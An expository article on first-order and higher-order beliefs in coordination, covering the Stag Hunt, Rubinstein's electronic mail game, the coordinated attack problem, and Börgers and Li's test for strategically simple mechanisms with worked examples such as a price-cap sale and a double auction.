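# First-order and higher-order beliefs in coordination among AI agents

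## What beliefs about beliefs are, and why coordination can need them

In game theory, a first-order belief is an agent's belief about what the other agents want. A higher-order belief is about what they believe, including what they believe about the agent itself. Such beliefs matter wherever the result of an action depends on what others do, as in auctions, traffic, computer networks, and interactions among AI systems that act for different owners.

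When a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who is looking at a phone, the pedestrian's beliefs matter as well as their aims, because they may not have noticed the car. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists whether the pedestrian has noticed the car among the things such a car would do well to model. The nesting can go further, since a pedestrian who has noticed the car may still wonder whether it will give way. Some interactions require no such modelling and others require a great deal, depending partly on the rules, which someone may be able to choose.

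### Rules, objectives and beliefs

Economists call the rules of an interaction a mechanism. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) defines a mechanism as a finite set of strategies for each agent and an outcome function that assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies. In an auction, the strategies are bids, and the outcome is who gets the object and at what price. An agent's objective, or utility function, ranks the outcomes numerically, and the agent acts to maximise the expected value of this function. Agents normally know the rules but not each other's objectives, so they can only form beliefs about those objectives.

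A best response is a strategy that maximises expected utility given a forecast of what the others will do. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Shengwu Li's *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth $40 to a bidder who considers bidding $50. If the best rival bid is under $40, both bids win at the same price, and if it is over $50, both lose. If it is between $40 and $50, bidding $50 wins the object for more than it is worth to the bidder. Bidding $40 therefore weakly dominates bidding $50, and a similar comparison rules out every other bid. Because $40 is the best bid whatever the others do, the bidder needs no beliefs about them. A mechanism that always offers every agent such a choice is called a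 dominant-strategy, or strategy-proof, mechanism.

People do not reliably recognize that truthful bidding is a weakly dominant strategy in a second-price auction. Li reports a 1987 laboratory experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which prices matched those expected from truthful bidding in at most 20 percent of second-price auctions, compared with 76 percent of ascending auctions, which are equivalent in theory. Even the seemingly modest assumption that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy can therefore fail.

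An agent without a dominant strategy has to forecast what the other agents will do. Börgers and Li distinguish first-order beliefs, which are probability distributions over the other agents' utility functions, from strategic beliefs, which are probability distributions over their strategies. Only the strategic belief is used to calculate a best response, so an agent that starts with beliefs about the others' objectives must use them to forecast the others' actions. Two small games from Dafoe and colleagues show how easy or hard that step can be.

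### When knowing the other's objective is enough, and when it is not

Two researchers choose which problem to work on, C or D. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Row is happy with either problem as long as the two work together. Column prefers C whatever Row does. If Row plays C, Column gets 1 from playing C and 0 from playing D, and if Row plays D, Column gets 0.5 from C and 0 from D. Dafoe and colleagues call this a one-sided assurance game. If Row knows what Column wants, Row can predict that Column will play C and do the same. Otherwise, Row may choose D for fear that Column will, which leaves both worse off.

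Row does not need to be certain of Column's preferences. Suppose Row thinks that Column has the preferences in the table with probability p, and otherwise always works on D. Playing C then earns Row p − 0.1(1 − p) and playing D earns 1 − p, so C is better once p exceeds 11/21, or about 0.52. Row's choice depends only on p, which is a first-order belief. Row does not need to consider what Column thinks of Row, because that does not affect Column's choice.

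In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Row hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Here Row can know Column's payoffs exactly and still not know which action to choose. Neither action is dominated, since each is the best response to itself. If Row expects Column to hunt stag with probability q, stag is worth q − 1.2(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 6/11, about 0.55. Column faces the same calculation, so Row's choice depends on how confident Row is that Column will hunt stag, which depends on how confident Row thinks Column is about Row, and so on. The payoffs alone don't determine where this regress ends. Two agents can consistently expect stag at every level of belief or hare at every level, although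 they earn nothing if they expect hare.

Dafoe and colleagues propose communication as the solution. If Row can say "stag" and Column understands, Column expects Row to hunt stag. Column's best response is then to hunt stag too, which gives Row a reason to do as announced. Row also has little motive to lie with these payoffs, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does. This assumes that the message arrives and that the sender can be confident it did.

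### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much depends on that supposition. Two agents play one of two possible games, depending on the state. Only one agent learns the state, and their computers exchange messages about it. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, give a version with simple numbers. Each agent either attacks or stays put, and staying put always gives 0. In the good state, each agent gets 0.4 from a joint attack, while a lone attacker gets −0.6. In the bad state, each agent gets −0.4 from a joint attack and a lone attacker gets −1.4, so attacking is worse than staying put whatever the partner does. The two states are equally likely beforehand.

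Agent 1 observes the state. If the state is good, agent 1's computer sends a message, agent 2's computer confirms receipt, agent 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. The channel loses each message with probability e, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each agent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent and received, and then acts.

In the good state, the expected value of attacking is 0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6, where q is the probability that the partner also attacks. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if the agent is more than 60 percent confident that its partner will attack. The rest of the argument proceeds by induction, one message at a time.

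In the bad state, agent 1 stays put. If agent 2 has received no message, either the state is bad, which had prior probability 1/2, or it is good and the first message was lost, which had prior probability e/2. Agent 2 therefore assigns the bad state a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.91 if e is 0.1, and also stays put.

Next take agent 1 in the good state, after its computer has sent the first message and received no confirmation. Two histories fit. The message went missing, with probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that the agent's own message was the casualty is

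e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e),

which is 0.526 at e = 0.1. In that case agent 2 has received nothing and, by the previous step, stays put. So agent 1 can be at most 47.4 percent confident of a joint attack, however optimistic it is about the other case. An attack is worth at most 0.474 − 0.6 = −0.126, and agent 1 stays put although it knows that the state is good.

Agent 2 is in the same position if it has received one message, sent one confirmation and heard nothing since. The probability that its confirmation was the message that got lost is again 0.526. If it was lost, agent 1 is in the position described in the previous paragraph and does not attack, so agent 2 does not attack either. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so by induction neither agent ever attacks in either state.

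When e is 0.1, the first ten messages all arrive about 35 percent of the time. Both agents then know that the state is good, know that the other knows it, and so on through ten levels, yet they behave as they would have with no messages at all. A more reliable channel does not change this. As e shrinks, the conversations get longer, but 1/(2 − e) falls towards one half while staying above it. If the good state had been common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end), a joint attack would have been an equilibrium. The attack would still not have been guaranteed, because staying put would have been an equilibrium too.

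*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, finds that the conclusion survives more realistic message timing and more than two players. But the result depends on particular features of the game. The chain only runs because attacking requires more confidence than the 47.4 percent an agent can have. The same argument would apply to the Stag Hunt above, with its threshold of 55 percent, but not to a game in which a lone attacker loses little. Each link in the chain also assumes another layer of rationality. After ten messages, the argument for staying put relies on each agent expecting the other to have followed a long chain of reasoning about the agent itself. An agent that doubts this may be right to attack.

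Coordination also depends on how the information is sent, and a few messages can work better than an endless exchange of confirmations. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the back-and-forth with a mediator that informs the two players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the risky, more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough. If a mediator writes to both agents once and the two deliveries fail independently with probability 0.1, an agent that gets the message is 90 percent sure that its partner got it too. This is more than the 60 percent needed in the earlier example, so attacking when the message arrives is a best response to a partner that does the same.

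### Common knowledge over unreliable channels

Computer scientists had met the same difficulty in a starker form, and they had to define what it means for a machine to know something. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the definition most useful here, which is that a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with the processor's information. This definition describes from the outside what follows from that information, so it doesn't require the processor to be aware of anything or to compute anything.

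Eφ means "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on up to Eᵏφ. Common knowledge of φ means that Eᵏφ holds for every k. The muddy children puzzle shows that the differences between these levels matter in practice. In the puzzle, k children have mud on their foreheads, each child can see the others' foreheads but not its own, and their father repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. If he first announces that at least one child is muddy, the muddy children all answer yes at the kth question. If he does not, they can never prove it, even when k is greater than one and every child can already see mud. The proof needs the announced fact to be known at level k, and before the announcement it is known only at level k − 1. When k is greater than one, telling each child privately would not help, because each child already knows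 that fact.

Some finite level is always enough in that puzzle, but no finite level is enough in the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on opposite hills win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. Suppose that some plan works after k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Its intended receiver must then attack even if it does not arrive, or the sender would sometimes attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with k messages. Repeating this argument reduces the number of messages to zero, but then the second general would have to attack without having heard of any plan, which he will not do.

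Halpern and Moses turn this into two general results. First, under any correct protocol for the problem, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Second, in a system that cannot guarantee message delivery, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have become common knowledge with no messages delivered. Together, these results imply that the generals never attack under a correct protocol.

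The generals insist on certainty, which real systems seldom do, but tolerating a little risk may not solve the problem. The agents in Rubinstein's example maximise expected utility and would accept a small chance of attacking alone, yet they still do not attack.

The theorem limits only what messages can add, so agents can still gain common knowledge in other ways. If every processor can read the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. If processors get all their knowledge from one shared memory, anything one of them knows is common knowledge. Designers can also install information in every agent before it joins the system, much as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, which practical networks can often attain and which are enough for acting together eventually or within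 a fixed time. For people, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that two or three levels of mutual knowledge may be enough in practice.

More mutual knowledge can sometimes hinder cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known, finite length, the two players can reason backwards from the last round, where defection is safe, and conclude that they should defect in every round. Dafoe and colleagues note that this argument requires at least as many levels of mutual knowledge about the length as there are rounds. Players with fewer levels cannot complete the argument, so their cooperation can survive.

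Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general result that poses a problem for anyone trying to predict such agents from outside. If an agent could justify an action by some chain of reasoning about rational partners, a change in the agent's beliefs can make that action the only one it could justify this way, and the change can be as slight as one likes over any finite number of orders. In their second version of the mail game, attacking is always best in the alternative to the good state, the channel loses half of its messages, and everybody attacks. An observer who had measured ten orders of belief perfectly could not tell the two versions apart by those beliefs alone.

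The theorem assumes that every action is strictly dominant under some payoffs the agents might consider possible. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) considers this assumption unnecessarily strong in many settings. A designer who can credibly rule out some payoffs is in a better position than the theorem implies.

### Two ways of counting orders

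So far, "first-order" has described beliefs about objectives, as it does in mechanism design. Researchers who build agents with a theory of mind, meaning a model of another agent's mental states, usually define the orders differently. An agent of order 0 has no model of its partner. An agent of order 1 predicts the action of a partner that it takes to be of order 0, an agent of order 2 predicts a partner of order 1, and so on. A first-order agent in this sense holds a prediction of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues use "first-order understanding" more loosely, to include both predictions of behaviour and knowledge of preferences, but not beliefs about beliefs.

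The two counts can disagree about whether first-order beliefs are enough in the same game. In the Stag Hunt, an order-1 agent might model its partner as hunting stag 70 percent of the time out of habit. Since 0.7 is more than 6/11, the agent hunts stag, and one could truthfully say that first-order reasoning was enough. But the 70 percent forecast comes from an assumption about habit that the partner's payoffs don't support. On the economists' count, an agent that knows only its partner's objective can reach any forecast between 0 and 1, so first-order beliefs don't determine whether it should hunt stag. In every game where agents move once and simultaneously, a forecast of actions is sufficient, because an agent needs nothing else to choose a best response. If "first-order" means such a forecast, the claim that first-order beliefs suffice is trivially true in these games.

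In the assurance game, the counts roughly agree. Column has a dominant choice, so it doesn't need a model of Row. An order-1 agent can therefore predict Column's choice, and so can an agent that knows only Column's objective. A designer would like to produce this kind of case on purpose.

### The design question

According to Börgers and Li, a designer might want to spare agents from reasoning about higher-order beliefs because the designer cannot predict what agents will do when the interaction is too hard for them, or does not want outcomes to depend on how clever each agent is. Evidence on how many levels of belief people can reason through is mixed. Dafoe and colleagues cite a finding of at least seven, while Börgers and Li point to experiments suggesting that higher-order beliefs are difficult to form. These beliefs can matter even in ordinary institutions such as a double auction, where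 a buyer and a seller each name a price. The seller wants to ask for just under what the buyer will offer, but the buyer's offer depends on what the buyer thinks the seller would accept, and potentially every further level of belief matters.

Agents in a dominant-strategy mechanism don't need beliefs about each other, but for many problems few such mechanisms exist, and they serve the designer's aims badly. Börgers and Li therefore study a larger class, which they call strategically simple. In these mechanisms, each agent can find a best choice from its beliefs about the others' objectives and certainty that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies, without any beliefs about beliefs. A designer then needs to know when such a mechanism is possible and what must be given up to use it.

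## Testing whether a mechanism needs only first-order beliefs

An agent in a strategically simple mechanism may still have to forecast what the others will do. Several forecasts may be consistent with its first-order belief, but the agent does not have to choose among them because at least one strategy is a best response to all of them. Börgers and Li (*Econometrica*, 2019) state this as a formal condition that a designer can check in four steps.

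### The procedure

1. For each agent and each objective it might have, list the strategies that are not weakly dominated. A strategy also drops out if a random mixture of other strategies weakly dominates it.
2. Take one agent and one first-order belief. Form every strategic belief compatible with it, by dividing the probability of each objective in any way at all among the strategies that are undominated for that objective.
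3. Find the agent's best responses to each of these strategic beliefs.
4. Check whether some strategy appears in every one of these sets of best responses.

The mechanism passes if the last check succeeds for every agent, every objective and every first-order belief that the designer wants to allow for.

Börgers and Li illustrate the second step with an opponent who has three strategies, L, M and R, and two possible objectives, each with probability 1/2. L and M are undominated under the first objective, and M and R are undominated under the second. A forecast that gives L and R half each is compatible with these probabilities, and so is certainty that the opponent will play M. Certainty of L is not, because an opponent with the second objective never plays L. The agent chooses between a gamble that pays 1 if the opponent plays M and 0 otherwise, and a safe strategy that always pays 0.6.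 The gamble is the only best response to certainty of M, and the safe strategy is the only best response to an even split between L and R. No strategy is best in both cases, so this mechanism fails the test.

In symbols, a mechanism is strategically simple if, for every agent i, every objective uᵢ and every first-order belief μᵢ under consideration,

⋂ { BRᵢ(uᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) : μ̂ᵢ ∈ 𝓜ᵢ(μᵢ) } ≠ ∅.

Here μ̂ᵢ is a strategic belief, and 𝓜ᵢ(μᵢ) is the set of all strategic beliefs compatible with μᵢ. BRᵢ(uᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) is the set of agent i's undominated strategies that maximise the expected value of uᵢ if the others play according to μ̂ᵢ. The notation "⋂ … ≠ ∅" means that at least one strategy must be in BRᵢ(uᵢ, μ̂ᵢ) for every μ̂ᵢ in 𝓜ᵢ(μᵢ).

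A strategic belief μ̂ᵢ is compatible with μᵢ if there is a joint distribution νᵢ over the others' strategies and objectives that meets three conditions. Its marginal distribution over strategies is μ̂ᵢ, its marginal distribution over objectives is μᵢ, and it assigns zero probability to any pairing of an objective with a strategy that is weakly dominated for that objective.

If the number of objectives is finite, a designer only has to check finitely many compatible beliefs, even though there are usually infinitely many. The beliefs to check are the extreme cases, each of which assigns one undominated strategy to each combination of the others' objectives. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a strategy that is best in every extreme case is also best in any mixture of them. The example with L, M and R has four extreme cases, because each of the two objectives can go with either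 of two strategies.

A dominant-strategy mechanism always passes the test, because a dominant strategy is a best response to every forecast. Börgers and Li also describe the test as two rounds of elimination. The first round, which is enough for a dominant-strategy mechanism, removes weakly dominated strategies. A mechanism passes the second if each agent has a strategy that is best, given its objective and first-order belief, whatever the others choose from their remaining strategies.

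### What the test assumes

The second step requires each agent to be certain that the others avoid weakly dominated strategies. It does not require the agent to believe that the others share this certainty. Whether trained agents justify even this much confidence is an empirical question, and *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) offers some evidence from language models.

Börgers and Li also assume that no agent gets the same utility from two different outcomes. They rule out such ties to simplify their arguments, but ties can change the result of the test, as they do in the sale below.

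With three or more agents, the test allows agent 1 to believe that agent 2's choice among undominated strategies is correlated with agent 3's objective, even though agent 2 cannot observe that objective. Börgers and Li allow such beliefs because their proofs rely on undominated strategies being exactly those that maximise expected utility under some forecast, and this equivalence can fail if the beliefs are excluded. They did not investigate how excluding them would change their results. Allowing these beliefs can make the test harder to pass but never easier. Li gives a version of the test in which each of the other agents follows a rule that depends only on its own objective. Taken literally, this version is more lenient with three or more agents, but the versions are equivalent when there are only two agents.

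The result also depends on which objectives and first-order beliefs the designer allows for. A mechanism that passes the test for one set of them also passes for any subset, and a mechanism that fails may pass once the designer can credibly exclude some objectives.

First-order beliefs can still be hard to form. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* (2024) notes that the definition assumes that agents have precise ones. For instance, an agent that knows only the average of the others' values has no single μᵢ to start from, and the test does not specify what that agent should do.

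*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) describes another class of mechanisms in which only first-order beliefs matter, but in a weaker sense. These beliefs are enough to determine whether agents are willing to take part and whether truthful reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best to report truthfully if the others do. An agent that assumes the others are honest can predict their reports directly from its belief about their objectives. In Börgers and Li's stronger sense, an agent cannot assume any particular equilibrium, so it has to consider everything the others might reasonably do. A claim that a system needs only first-order beliefs could have either meaning, so it helps to check which is intended.

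### A sale with a price cap

Suppose a designer wants to help a seller and a buyer trade one object, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. A simple solution is a posted price. The designer sets a price in advance, and the object changes hands if both agree. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that mechanisms like this are essentially the only ones that give both traders a dominant strategy. Their weakness is that the designer has to set the price without knowing anything the traders know.

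Börgers and Li propose to turn the posted price into a cap. The seller may refuse to trade or name any price up to the cap, and the buyer then accepts or rejects that price. They credit the idea to Börgers and Smith (2012), *Robustly Ranking Mechanisms*.

In a numerical example, the buyer's value is one of ten numbers, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 10.5, which the seller considers equally likely. Prices are whole numbers, the cap is 8, and the seller is risk-neutral with a cost of 3.5.

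In the first step of the test, the buyer has only one undominated strategy, which is to accept every price below its value and reject all others. Any other strategy would either reject a profitable price or accept a loss. The seller has five undominated strategies, the prices from 4 to 8. A lower price would mean a loss if the buyer accepted, and refusing to trade is never better than asking 4 and sometimes worse.

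Each type of buyer has only one undominated strategy, so the seller's first-order belief is compatible with only one strategic belief. The good sells at price t if the buyer's value is above t, which is true of 11 − t of the ten values. The seller's expected profit is therefore (t − 3.5)(11 − t)/10.

| Price | Probability of a sale | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
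| 6 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.35 |

The seller asks 7. Only one forecast is compatible, so there is only one set of best responses and the fourth step cannot fail. The same is true for any other seller. A risk-averse seller whose utility is the square root of its profit would ask 6 instead, but would still need only its belief about the buyer's value. The buyer has a dominant strategy, so it does not need even a first-order belief. The seller has five undominated strategies, but this does not matter because nobody has to predict which one it will choose.

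At a posted price of 8, which this seller would accept, the probability of trade rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the seller's expected profit from 1.35 to 1.40, and the buyer's expected gain from 0.45 to 0.80. The cap also lowers the price when a seller would otherwise ask for more. If the cost were 6.5, for example, the seller's best price would be 9 without the cap and 8 with it.

Whatever the seller believes, the cap is also at least as efficient as a posted price of 8. A seller who would accept 8 will name a price of 8 or less, so every buyer who would have paid 8 still gets the object. Any additional trades are worthwhile, since a seller who avoids dominated strategies never asks less than its cost. Börgers and Smith recommend this kind of comparison, which rules out weakly dominated strategies and assumes almost nothing about beliefs. The outcome is still not fully efficient, because buyers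 with values of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 would pay more than the seller's cost but don't get the object at a price of 7.

The seller's choice depends on fairly small differences in belief. It prefers 7 to 8 only if it thinks that fewer than 7/9 (about 78 percent) of the buyers who would pay 7 would also pay 8. The figure in the example is 75 percent, so a small error can lead to the wrong price, although choosing 8 here would cost the seller only 0.05.

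Errors about the buyer's rationality can cost the seller more. Suppose the buyer rejects any price that leaves it a gain of less than 2, perhaps because it has learned to bargain hard in repeated dealings. In a single sale, this strategy is weakly dominated. A seller that doesn't expect it still asks 7, but now sells with probability 0.2 and earns 0.70, half of what it had calculated. If it knew about the buyer's strategy, it would ask 6 and earn 0.75.

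The half-unit values in the example avoid ties. If the buyer's possible values were the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a buyer with a value of 7 would be indifferent to buying at 7, so accepting and rejecting that price would both be undominated. If all indifferent buyers accept, the seller should ask 7, as before. But if those with a value of 7 refuse and the other indifferent buyers accept, the seller can expect to earn only 1.05 by asking 7 and 1.35 by asking 8. The seller's first-order belief no longer determines its best price, so the mechanism fails the test. A designer can prevent this by allowing only prices that no trader's value can equal.

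### Why the double auction fails

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a more even-handed arrangement, in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at a price between the two offers, which I assume here is the midpoint.

 

Now suppose the same traders can make only even offers, so the price is always a whole number and there are still no ties. Either side can also decline to trade. A buyer would like to match the seller's demand exactly, because a lower offer loses the deal and a higher one raises the price. Each even offer below the buyer's value is therefore the unique best response to a demand of the same amount, so all these offers are undominated. A buyer with a value of 10.5 could reasonably offer 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

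The seller's first-order belief is now compatible with very different forecasts of the buyers' offers. If every buyer offers the largest even number below its value, asking 6 earns the seller 1.65 on average, compared with 1.25 for asking 4 and 1.45 for asking 8. If every buyer with a value above 4 instead offers exactly 4, asking 4 earns 0.35 and asking more earns nothing. The only best response is 6 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the intersection of the best responses is empty and the mechanism fails.

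A seller who knows for certain that the buyer's value is 10.5 still needs higher-order beliefs to choose an ask, because the seller should ask 10 if the buyer will offer 10 and 4 if the buyer will offer 4.

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, each side's offer depends on its own value and its beliefs about the other's value. These first-order beliefs are not enough on their own, because the equilibrium also assumes that each side correctly anticipates how the other turns its value into an offer. Even this assumption may not determine what each side should offer. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) proved in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that many equilibria exist for a class of beliefs.

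A small rule change removes the problem. Li points out that if the seller's demand alone sets the price, the buyer can do no better than to offer its full value, because its offer no longer affects what it pays. The seller is then in the same position as under the price cap, but without the cap. With whole-number offers and the beliefs above, the seller again asks 7.

Agents may still learn to play a mechanism well even if it fails the test. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, ask when agents who understand one mechanism can apply that understanding to another. In one of their examples, the seller changes the minimum price in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that has mastered one version can apply its reasoning to another if it recognises how the two correspond. Yet first-price auctions fail Börgers and Li's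 test for much the same reason as the double auction, which is that a rival with a given value could reasonably make many different bids.

### A table in which both agents may need beliefs

In the price-cap sale, only the seller ever needs a belief about the other side. Börgers and Li also give an example in which either agent may need one, and the mechanism still passes the test. Two agents choose among three outcomes, a, b and c, by simultaneously picking a column (agent 1) and a row (agent 2) of a table.

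| | T | M1 | M2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | a | a | a | a |
| C1 | a | b | b | b |
| C2 | a | a | c | c |
| R | a | b | b | c |

The table is easier to follow as a vote. Either agent can impose the default, a, by voting for it (T for agent 1, L for agent 2). Agent 1 can also vote for b strongly (M1) or weakly (M2), or vote for c (B). Agent 2 can also vote for b (C1), or vote for c strongly (C2) or weakly (R). If the agents vote for the same outcome, they get it. If agent 1 votes for b and agent 2 for c, a strong vote beats a weak one, two weak votes give b, and two strong votes give a. If agent 1 votes for c and agent 2 for b, the result is b.

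The first step gives the following undominated strategies, where "cab" means that an agent likes c best, then a, then b.

| Ranking | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| abc or acb | T | L |
| bac | M1 | C1 |
| bca | M2 | C1 |
| cab | T or B | C2 |
| cba | B | C2 or R |

Only agent 1 with the ranking cab and agent 2 with the ranking cba have no dominant strategy. In every other case, the agent has one and so passes the test without any beliefs.

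Suppose agent 1 has the ranking cab, with utility 1 for c, x for a and 0 for b. T gives a for certain. B gives a against L, b against C1, and c against C2 or R. To compare T and B, agent 1 needs the probabilities that agent 2 plays L, that it plays C1, and that it plays either C2 or R. Its first-order belief about agent 2's ranking gives all three, because agent 2 plays L if it ranks a first, C1 if it ranks b first, and either C2 or R if it ranks c first. Agent 1 cannot tell from this belief whether an agent 2 with the ranking cba will play C2 or R, but B gives c either way.

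If agent 1 considers all six rankings equally likely, the probabilities of C2 and R add up to 1/3, and the probability of C2 can be anything from 1/6 to 1/3. However the 1/3 is split, B is worth x/3 + 1/3 and T is worth x, so B is better whenever x is below 1/2. For example, at x = 0.4, B is worth 0.467 and T is worth 0.4.

Now take agent 2 with the ranking cba, and let its utility be 1 for c, z for b and 0 for a. C2 and R give the same outcome against T and the same outcome against B. They differ only against M1, where C2 gives a and R gives b, and against M2, where C2 gives c and R gives b. C2 is therefore better if

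(1 − z) × Pr(M2) > z × Pr(M1).

Agent 1 plays M1 only if its ranking is bac and M2 only if its ranking is bca, and these strategies are dominant for those rankings. Agent 2's first-order belief therefore fixes the probabilities of M1 and M2. It leaves open whether an agent 1 with the ranking cab will play T or B. Agent 2 cares about this, since the result is a in one case and c in the other, but its choice between C2 and R would not change the result. The mechanism passes the test for both agents. Börgers and Li's theorem on local dictators generalises this pattern, in which only one agent's open choice affects the outcome.

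The example depends heavily on agents avoiding dominated strategies. Börgers and Li consider a stricter test, in which an agent trusts the others to play a dominant strategy if they have one but makes no assumption about them otherwise. The price cap passes this test because the buyer always has a dominant strategy, but the table fails it. If an agent 2 with the ranking cba might mistakenly vote for b by playing C1, then with equal probabilities for the six rankings and x = 0.4, B would be worth only 0.3 to agent 1, and T would be the better choice. A designer who doubts the agents' competence therefore has reason to prefer the price cap's structure.

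Börgers and Li claim that if a mechanism passes the test, its designer can explain the right choice simply and persuasively, even though that choice may not be obvious. For example, the designer could tell agent 1 that if it ranks c first and b last, it should vote for c when it thinks the other agent is sufficiently more likely to favour c than b. Börgers and Li suggest an experiment to test whether people understand and accept such explanations more readily in strategically simple mechanisms than in others.

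A smaller mechanism can fail the test that this one passes. Börgers and Li present one in which agent 1 can either end the game with outcome a or continue. If agent 1 continues, agent 2 has the same choice. If both continue, agent 1 either chooses b or lets agent 2 choose between c and a.

An agent 1 with the ranking cba that values c at 1, b at 0.7 and a at 0 should certainly continue, but it then has to decide between taking b and letting agent 2 choose. We again assume that it considers all six rankings equally likely for agent 2. An agent 2 that ranks a first ends the game. One with the ranking bac continues and would choose a, while one with the ranking bca or cba continues and would choose c. But an agent 2 with the ranking cab has two undominated strategies. It can end the game with a, or it can continue in the hope of getting c, at the risk that agent 1 takes b.

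If agent 2 would end the game when its ranking is cab, letting it choose is worth 0.017 less to agent 1 than taking b. If agent 2 would continue, letting it choose is worth 0.033 more than taking b. Agent 1's first-order belief does not determine which of these agent 2 would do. An agent 2 with the ranking cab has the same problem, because it should continue only if agent 1 is likely enough to let it choose. Each agent's decision depends on what it expects the other to expect, as in the double auction, even though this mechanism has only three strategies for each agent and three outcomes.

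## What such mechanisms can and cannot achieve

The double auction and the small three-outcome game fail the test for the same reason. In each, some pair of preferences leaves both agents with more than one reasonable strategy, and either agent's choice can change the outcome. Börgers and Li prove that, under certain conditions, a mechanism fails the test exactly when such a pair exists.

### The local dictatorship theorem

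Given each agent's ranking of the outcomes, we can remove every strategy that another of that agent's strategies weakly dominates. An agent is a local dictator for these rankings if each of its remaining strategies determines the outcome, whichever of their remaining strategies the others play. The theorem states that a mechanism is strategically simple if and only if every combination of rankings that the designer allows for has a local dictator. The dictator can differ between combinations.

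The theorem applies to rich domains, in which a designer who allows for a ranking must also allow for every utility function that produces it and every first-order belief about the others' utility functions. It does not cover a designer who assumes that all agents are risk-neutral, or that each agent considers the others' preferences independent. On such narrower domains, a mechanism with local dictators still passes the test, but a mechanism without them might pass too. Börgers and Li report no useful results for those cases.

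The theorem lets designers quickly show that a mechanism fails. In the double auction with even offers, for example, they can examine two of the undominated strategies for a seller with a cost of 3.5 and two for a buyer with a value of 10.5.

| | Buyer offers 4 | Buyer offers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 4 | Trade at 4 | Trade at 5 |
| Seller asks 6 | No trade | Trade at 6 |

The mechanism fails because neither agent can fix the outcome alone, and we can see this without calculating any expected utilities. In the price-cap sale, by contrast, the buyer has only one undominated strategy for each value, so the seller is the local dictator throughout.

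Local dictators are enough because, for any given objectives of the others, an agent either dictates the outcome or cannot affect it. In either case, its best choice does not depend on how the others choose among their undominated strategies, so it can find that choice from its first-order belief alone.

The converse takes more work. Suppose an agent is choosing between strategies s and s′, and another agent with a known objective has two undominated strategies, t and t′. Write g(s, t) for the outcome when they play s and t. The proof shows that

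u(g(s, t)) − u(g(s′, t)) = u(g(s, t′)) − u(g(s′, t′)).

The equation means that the advantage of s over s′ must be the same against t as against t′. As the agent's first-order belief changes gradually from one that favours s to one that favours s′, the two strategies tie at some point (or each ties with the next in a chain of strategies between them). If the equation did not hold, moving a little probability from t to t′ would break the tie. But the first-order belief allows any division of probability between t and t′, so neither strategy would be best for every forecast compatible with that belief.

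We can choose the agent's utilities so that no two differences between outcomes are equal. The equation then holds only if the agent's choice alone determines the outcome, which makes the agent a dictator, or if the agent's choice has no effect, which makes both sides zero. This is true of every agent. If more than one outcome is possible, at least one agent's choice must affect the outcome, and two agents cannot both be dictators, so there is exactly one dictator.

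This step fails for agents known to be risk-neutral. Such a seller gains as much when the price rises from 4 to 5 as when it rises from 5 to 6, so the equation can hold by coincidence.

### Why the sum of utilities is out of reach

Once the rankings are fixed, only the local dictator's beliefs and strength of preference can affect the outcome. A designer who wants to maximise the sum of the agents' utilities also needs to account for the other agents' strength of preference.

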